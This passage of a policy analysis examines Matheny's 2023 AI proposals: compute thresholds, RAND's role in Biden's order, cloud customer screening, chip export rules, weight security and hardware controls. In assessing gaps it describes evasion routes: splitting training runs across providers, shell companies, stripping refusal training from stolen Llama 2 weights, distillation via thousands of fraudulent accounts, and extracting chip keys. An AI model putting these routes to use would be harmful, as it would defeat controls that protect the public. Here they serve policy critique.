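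Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, avoids the threshold more directly. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with its R1 model, to train much smaller models. One with 32 billion parameters solved 73 per cent of the problems on a mathematics competition, against 80 per cent for R1. A model of the same size, trained by trial and error without R1's examples, solved 47 per cent. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. For laws without such a provision, the usual defence is that the stronger model must have passed the threshold first, but that helps only if its developer falls under the same law. It would not have helped in DeepSeek's case, because R1 was built on DeepSeek-V3 and stayed far below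 10^26 operations.

A third problem is computing spent after training. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, and 88 per cent when the company let it use 172 times as much computing to solve them, with no change in the training total. Epoch AI also concluded in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably taken less computing to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier. Matheny's three triggers address this problem better than the laws that came later. Running a model with that much computing for many users requires a large cluster, and he would have had companies report large clusters whatever they used them for.

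Defenders of thresholds mostly concede that computing is a crude measure. Heim and Koessler, two governance researchers, argued in 2024 that it should serve as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, with the judgement left to tests. That argument supports a reporting rule, under which a mistake only means some paperwork for a developer, but it is a poor defence of licensing, because a mistake there could stop a harmless project. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that regulators look at companies instead, for instance at their spending on AI research. This avoids most of the problems with distillation and later computing, because the duties follow the developer from one model to the next. But it would miss a new company with one dangerous model, as would the revenue test California uses for its strictest duties.

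### RAND's part in the order

In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped to write Biden's executive order, including the reporting requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) summarised the story the next day. Politico's reporter, Brendan Bordelon, had obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees expressed concern about the organisation's work on AI. In an interview with Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, he said that it was not unusual for a think tank to be close to government, but that people were troubled by RAND's link to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and worries a great deal about AI as a threat to human survival.

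Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny on 13 September 2024 about RAND's role in Biden's executive order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz claimed that RAND staff drafted text for the order. According to his letter, Matheny himself had said, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had assisted the White House with it, and Politico had reported that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist, and others supplied "substantial" written drafts, above all for Section 4. Cruz also claimed that the order "captures all six" of the policy recommendations in Alstott's September 2023 testimony to the Senate. He did not mention Matheny's June 2023 testimony to the House.

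RAND has never denied helping. A spokesperson first described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. An AI researcher quoted in Politico, and then in Liberty Nation, thought this was worse than technical help, because whoever makes the first recommendation sets the government's priorities. In September 2025, RAND told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*, 2025) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had provided expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. This is compatible with his earlier admission, which was about RAND, not himself.

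The drafting help is therefore well supported, although its extent depends on Politico's reporting, and Cruz's letter adds no documents. The resemblance between Alstott's testimony and the order is much weaker evidence. The two texts would be expected to agree if he was supplying drafts in the weeks around his testimony, and their agreement proves nothing more. The link to Matheny's testimony is weaker still. Both he and the order use the figure 10^26, but that is the first power of ten above the estimates for GPT-4, so anyone who wanted a round number just above existing models might have chosen it. The order's cluster threshold is a hundred times his, and its limit for biological models does not appear in his statement.

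Cruz also wrote that the rule let officials monitor "all companies developing, or even considering developing, an AI model", but its thresholds excluded nearly all of them. RAND's influence had limits too. In April 2023 Alstott circulated a plan for licensing advanced AI, but Biden's order required no licences. Alstott said about 40 congressional staffers had received the plan, and he stressed that it was not a RAND report.

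### The money behind the advice

Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. Matheny could spend both sums at his discretion. In his letter, Cruz rounds the total to $16 million and says all of it was for AI work. Matheny's June statement does not mention the gifts. RAND's rules require it to name the funders of its published research, but testimony does not count as research.

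Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, and in September 2023 Matheny joined the trust that helps oversee that company. RAND said it had reviewed the appointment for conflicts and that he had no financial interest. Matheny left the trust in December 2023, so Cruz was out of date when he called him a member nine months later. Open Philanthropy had also given $97 million to Murdick's centre, CSET, so two of the five witnesses led organisations with the same large donor. By October 2023, the House Science Committee also had an AI fellow from the Horizon Institute, a programme the foundation had set up.

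*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* quotes critics who feared that the network would distract Congress from present harms and protect the leading companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said licensing would entrench the few firms able to cope with it. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for the foundation, answered that rules for frontier models put costs on companies that already have vast resources and spare everyone else. Levine's argument is more convincing for a reporting duty at 10^26 operations, because a company that can spend $140 million on a training run can afford to report it, and its smaller competitors would not have to report. His argument is weaker for Matheny's 1,000-chip threshold, which would have covered some of those competitors.

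RAND says that no funder influences its conclusions. There is no evidence that the foundation dictated any, and Matheny's sympathies long predated the grants. In 2017 he told an effective altruism forum that even junior government posts carried "incredible influence". The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) sensibly points out that donors often choose people who already agree with them, and that this still gives the donors' preferences more weight in the debate. Bordelon told Schreckinger that policy experts who thought the focus on extinction was mistaken had become reluctant to say so on the record, because so many of their institutions might want the money.

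Matheny asked the committee in June 2023 to make sure NIST had enough resources. On 14 December, the committee's leaders from both parties, including Lucas and Lofgren, wrote to NIST about planned research grants connected with the new AI Safety Institute. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, RAND was the intended partner. The members wanted to know how NIST chose recipients, and criticised it for a lack of transparency and for not announcing a competition for the grants. They also warned that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy".

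## Controlling access to computing, models and chips

Three of Matheny's other proposals were meant to restrict access to dangerous technology, which his reporting rule would not do because a company that reports a training run can still carry it out. Cloud companies and AI developers would have to know who their customers are, developers would have to protect their models from theft, and future chips would block the training of large models that lack safeguards. He wanted federal contracts to require the customer checks and the protection against theft, as he also proposed for testing. He asked only for research on the chips.

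### Customer screening

Matheny wanted cloud providers with federal contracts to screen "all customers before training large AI models", but he did not describe the screening. A bank checks a customer's identity, its owners if it is a company, and whether its payments make sense for its business. A cloud provider could make similar checks using a company registration, the source of payment and the names of the owners. It would also have to work out whether the customer was about to train a large model. Heim and colleagues argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that providers can often recognise a large training run from the number of chips, the length of the rental and the traffic between machines. Providers normally cannot see the code or the data, so they would not know what the model was for.

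If providers screen only runs above Matheny's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, a customer could avoid notice by splitting a larger run among them. For example, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations could be divided equally among three companies, each of which would see only 4 × 10^25. Using the companies in sequence is technically easy, because a half-trained model can be saved as files that the next provider loads to continue training. Using all three at once is harder because the chips have to keep exchanging updates, but researchers at Google DeepMind reported a method in 2023 that cut this traffic about 500-fold. Someone would have to collect all three companies' records to find the total, and Matheny did not propose that.

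Using a shell company is even simpler. A firm registered in Singapore with a local director and bank account passes any check of name, address and payment, so the provider has to look for the owners, who can conceal their ownership through other companies.

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to address this. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, and to identify anyone who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least a quarter of it. If five partners each owned a fifth of a customer, the provider would not have had to identify any of them unless one was clearly in charge. Providers would also have had to tell Commerce when a foreign customer's order could train a large model useful for cyber attacks. Commerce had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office and revoked Executive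 Order 14110, on which the training reports depended.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

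The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, narrows that exemption. An exporter needs a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Those that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence.

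| Measure | Customers it covers | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matheny's proposal | All | Training a "large" model | Not adopted |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | Foreign customers of US cloud companies | Opening an account; extra report for large training runs | Not in force |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | Companies based in or owned from China, Macau and other embargoed countries | More than 12 million units of processing performance | In force |
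| Cloud Security Act | Any suspected of misuse | Provider's own suspicion; reporting is voluntary | Introduced in June 2026 |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the trigger in the November rule, which is measured as a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s, or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. That is close to the 1,000 chips at which Matheny wanted companies to report a cluster. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s, which fall below the limit, could still perform the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3 in just under four months.

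The rule is harder to evade by splitting a training run than a limit on total operations would be. The limit applies to computing capacity, so a customer cannot stay under it by moving a half-trained model from one large data centre to the next, and the rule counts the combined capacity of data centres that are linked to work as one. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of four unconnected providers, and each provider would be below the limit if it had no other Chinese customers.

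The ultimate-parent test catches ordinary subsidiaries, but a shell company with a Singaporean owner on paper could still get through, because the exporter's duty depends on what it knows. Export law counts wilful blindness as knowledge, but not an honest failure to find out. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, and says some of the chips may have ended up in China. The rule therefore also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American-owned and the exporter files reports.

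It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so a provider would need to know what a customer's programs were doing before relying on the exemption.

The November rule is much narrower than what Matheny asked for. It restricts customers by nationality, so an American or European group that wanted to build a dangerous model could rent as many chips as it could afford. The rule also applies to overseas data centres, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company renting chips inside the United States. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act as a response to renting from American providers, but the bill would only allow those providers to report suspected misuse. In January 2026 the House passed a stronger bill, the Remote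 Access Security Act, which would bring remote use of chips under export law.

### Stolen weights

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for suspicious use and close accounts. None of this works once somebody has stolen a copy of the weights, because the thief can run the model on other machines. The copied model is still trained to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported in 2023 that they had removed it from the largest version of Llama 2 with one chip and less than $200.

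Model weights can also be copied quickly. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, which a connection of one gigabit a second can transfer in 27 minutes. A leak a few months before the hearing showed how hard weights are to contain. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the internet forum 4chan.

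Matheny asked for "security requirements to prevent the theft of large AI models" but did not specify them. RAND later supplied some in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. Nevo and colleagues reviewed past attacks and interviewed more than two dozen experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They found 38 distinct ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, unknown software flaws, tampered hardware, bribed employees and physical break-ins. They also defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should withstand.

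| Level | Attacker | Resources RAND assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hacker | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gang or insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

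RAND thought that no company could reach level 5 without years of work and help from the government's security agencies. For the near term, it recommended keeping few copies of the weights, limiting how many people can access them and hardening every program that can read them. The levels are still a useful scale, but the budgets are out of date because they are based on human experts doing the work. By 2026 AI agents were breaking into other organisations during tests, so an attack that needed ten people in 2024 may need far fewer now.

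Leading developers have adopted parts of this advice. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable models, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and a limit on how fast data can leave its systems. A hypothetical limit of one megabit a second would stretch the 27-minute copy to 18 days, giving the company time to notice. Anthropic meant the controls to protect against criminals and most other non-state attackers, and said they did not cover the most sophisticated attackers. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 used RAND's security levels and recommended level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

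These are the companies' own commitments. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect unreleased model weights, but it doesn't set a required level of security. Matheny's contract terms could have set one, at least for companies that wanted federal business. The November rule also removed the special export classification for model weights, as Morrison Foerster point out. That classification was part of Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. Requiring an export licence would not have prevented theft anyway.

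### Distillation

A competitor may not need a rival's weights. It can distil the rival's model by training its own model on the answers. DeepSeek used this method with its own R1. Protecting the weights from theft does not prevent distillation, because the competitor never takes them and looks like a paying customer.

Customer screening by AI developers, which Matheny listed without explanation, is the part of his proposal that bears on distillation. OpenAI introduced a version in April 2025, when it began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document before they could use some of its advanced models. Determined customers can get round such checks by using many accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. That is an average of fewer than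 700 exchanges per account, which would not look odd for a busy programmer. A developer has to spot that the accounts belong together, which checking them one at a time will not reveal.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). They have a point, since American companies also use it and it is not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

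The importance of distillation is less clear. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them offered a measurement. DeepSeek's small models gained a great deal from R1's answers, but the company first needed good models of its own. If the American official is right, even strong protection of model weights leaves open the route that Chinese companies use most.

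### Chips that refuse to train

The chip controls were the most ambitious item on Matheny's list, because a chip only multiplies numbers. Those calculations don't show how many other chips are being used for the same model or whether the finished model will refuse to help with a cyber weapon.

In a 2024 RAND paper, Kulp and colleagues described two ways around the first difficulty. Under "offline licensing", a chip would do a fixed amount of work and then slow down or stop until its owner loaded a new digitally signed licence. With a "fixed set", a small group of chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside, so nobody could link thousands of them to train a large model. Yonadav Shavit had proposed another approach in 2023, in which chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights they were processing. A developer would later show its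 training records to inspectors, who could check them against the fingerprints.

None of these would let a chip detect missing safeguards. People would have to decide whether a project was safe, and the chip would enforce their decision by accepting or refusing a licence. The measure therefore depends on the general method of safety testing that Matheny put first on his list of research projects. Some of the parts exist, such as the secret key that Nvidia's recent data-centre chips use to prove their identity, but that is a long way from assessing a training run, so the idea is still the research "moonshot" it was in 2023.

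Matheny had raised tracking and remote throttling in the Senate that spring, and both are less demanding uses of the same technology. In April, he wanted the government to license harmless uses of chips that can be throttled. A chip that the seller can slow down is safer to sell abroad, so he saw hardware controls partly as a way to permit more trade.

### Checking where a chip is

Finding out where a chip is is much easier than controlling what it does. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, could therefore take little more than 3 milliseconds, while one to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26. Slow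 networks can make a chip seem further away than it is, but it can't seem nearer unless somebody extracts the key.

In October 2025, American university researchers showed that equipment costing less than $1,000 could extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors. A smuggler could also keep the chip offline, which would alert the seller but leave the smuggler with a working chip. The method does not help against remote rental, where the chip stays in Malaysia as promised but the customer is in China.

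The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in May 2025, would require checks of this kind on exported AI chips. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options are inspections, statements from companies and location signals from the chips. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill refers to "periodic" audits, so a smuggler who knows the date could move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and requiring surprise visits would strengthen the bill.

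Chipmakers have opposed the bill. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who sits on the science committee and co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia's engineers had told him in private that they could meet the requirements. Newsroom America notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. But Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location, so it is hard to believe that basic location tracking is infeasible.

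Nvidia's stronger argument, made in August 2025, is that a built-in "kill switch" would be a gift to hackers, because anyone who got control of it could disable machines that hospitals and banks rely on. This is a serious objection to the remote throttling that Matheny favoured in April. It applies much less to a location check, which can report a missing chip without turning it off. The company also fears for its sales. China's internet regulator summoned it in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and foreign customers who suspect American control may prefer to buy from Huawei.

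The Act had not become law by early December 2026, but its chances of passing had improved. It was one of three chip bills that its supporters wanted to add to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

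### Export controls and Taiwan

Location checks are worth having only if the government limits where chips may go. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and exporters still need a licence to sell them to Chinese companies anywhere. Trump has relaxed the policy for less advanced chips. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, and the US government was to receive 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 performs as many operations a second as the H100 and has more memory, so it is suitable for training large models. The November rule then tightened access through foreign data centres. The resulting policy is slightly odd, since a Chinese company may be able to buy a powerful chip with permission, but can rent a large number of them abroad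 only if the provider has permission too.

Murdick's argument that export controls need allies is strongest for chipmaking equipment. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so an American ban would achieve little without Dutch cooperation. The MATCH Act, another bill proposed for the defence package, would press allies to match American limits on such equipment. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported China's objections to the package in July.

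The November rule also relies on pressure: the Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips. The threat may make Malaysia or Thailand inspect data centres more carefully, but it is not the cooperation Murdick had in mind, and he had warned the committee that other countries adapt to American restrictions.

Taiwan's large share of chip production complicates these controls. When McCormick said the island made 100 per cent of AI chips, Matheny put the figure at 90 per cent. His figure resembles a 2021 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Boston Consulting Group that Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's capacity for the smallest class of chip circuits in 2019. In 2024, they estimated its share at 69 per cent for 2022, with the rest in South Korea. McCormick was closer on AI chips, since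 the Taiwanese company TSMC made nearly all of them.

Matheny proposed helping Taiwan with a "porcupine defense", large numbers of small weapons, such as mobile missiles and sea mines, that would inflict heavy losses on a landing force. He did not mention the other obvious remedy, building chip factories elsewhere, though Lucas had just congratulated him on joining the committee that would select trustees for a new national semiconductor centre. TSMC has since started production in Arizona, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.

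The same concentration makes hardware controls practical. As long as one company manufactures almost every advanced AI chip and Nvidia designs most of them, a feature that the US government requires in Nvidia's chips would cover most of the world's new AI computing. It would not cover Huawei's chips, so it would become less effective with each Chinese buyer that switches to Huawei.
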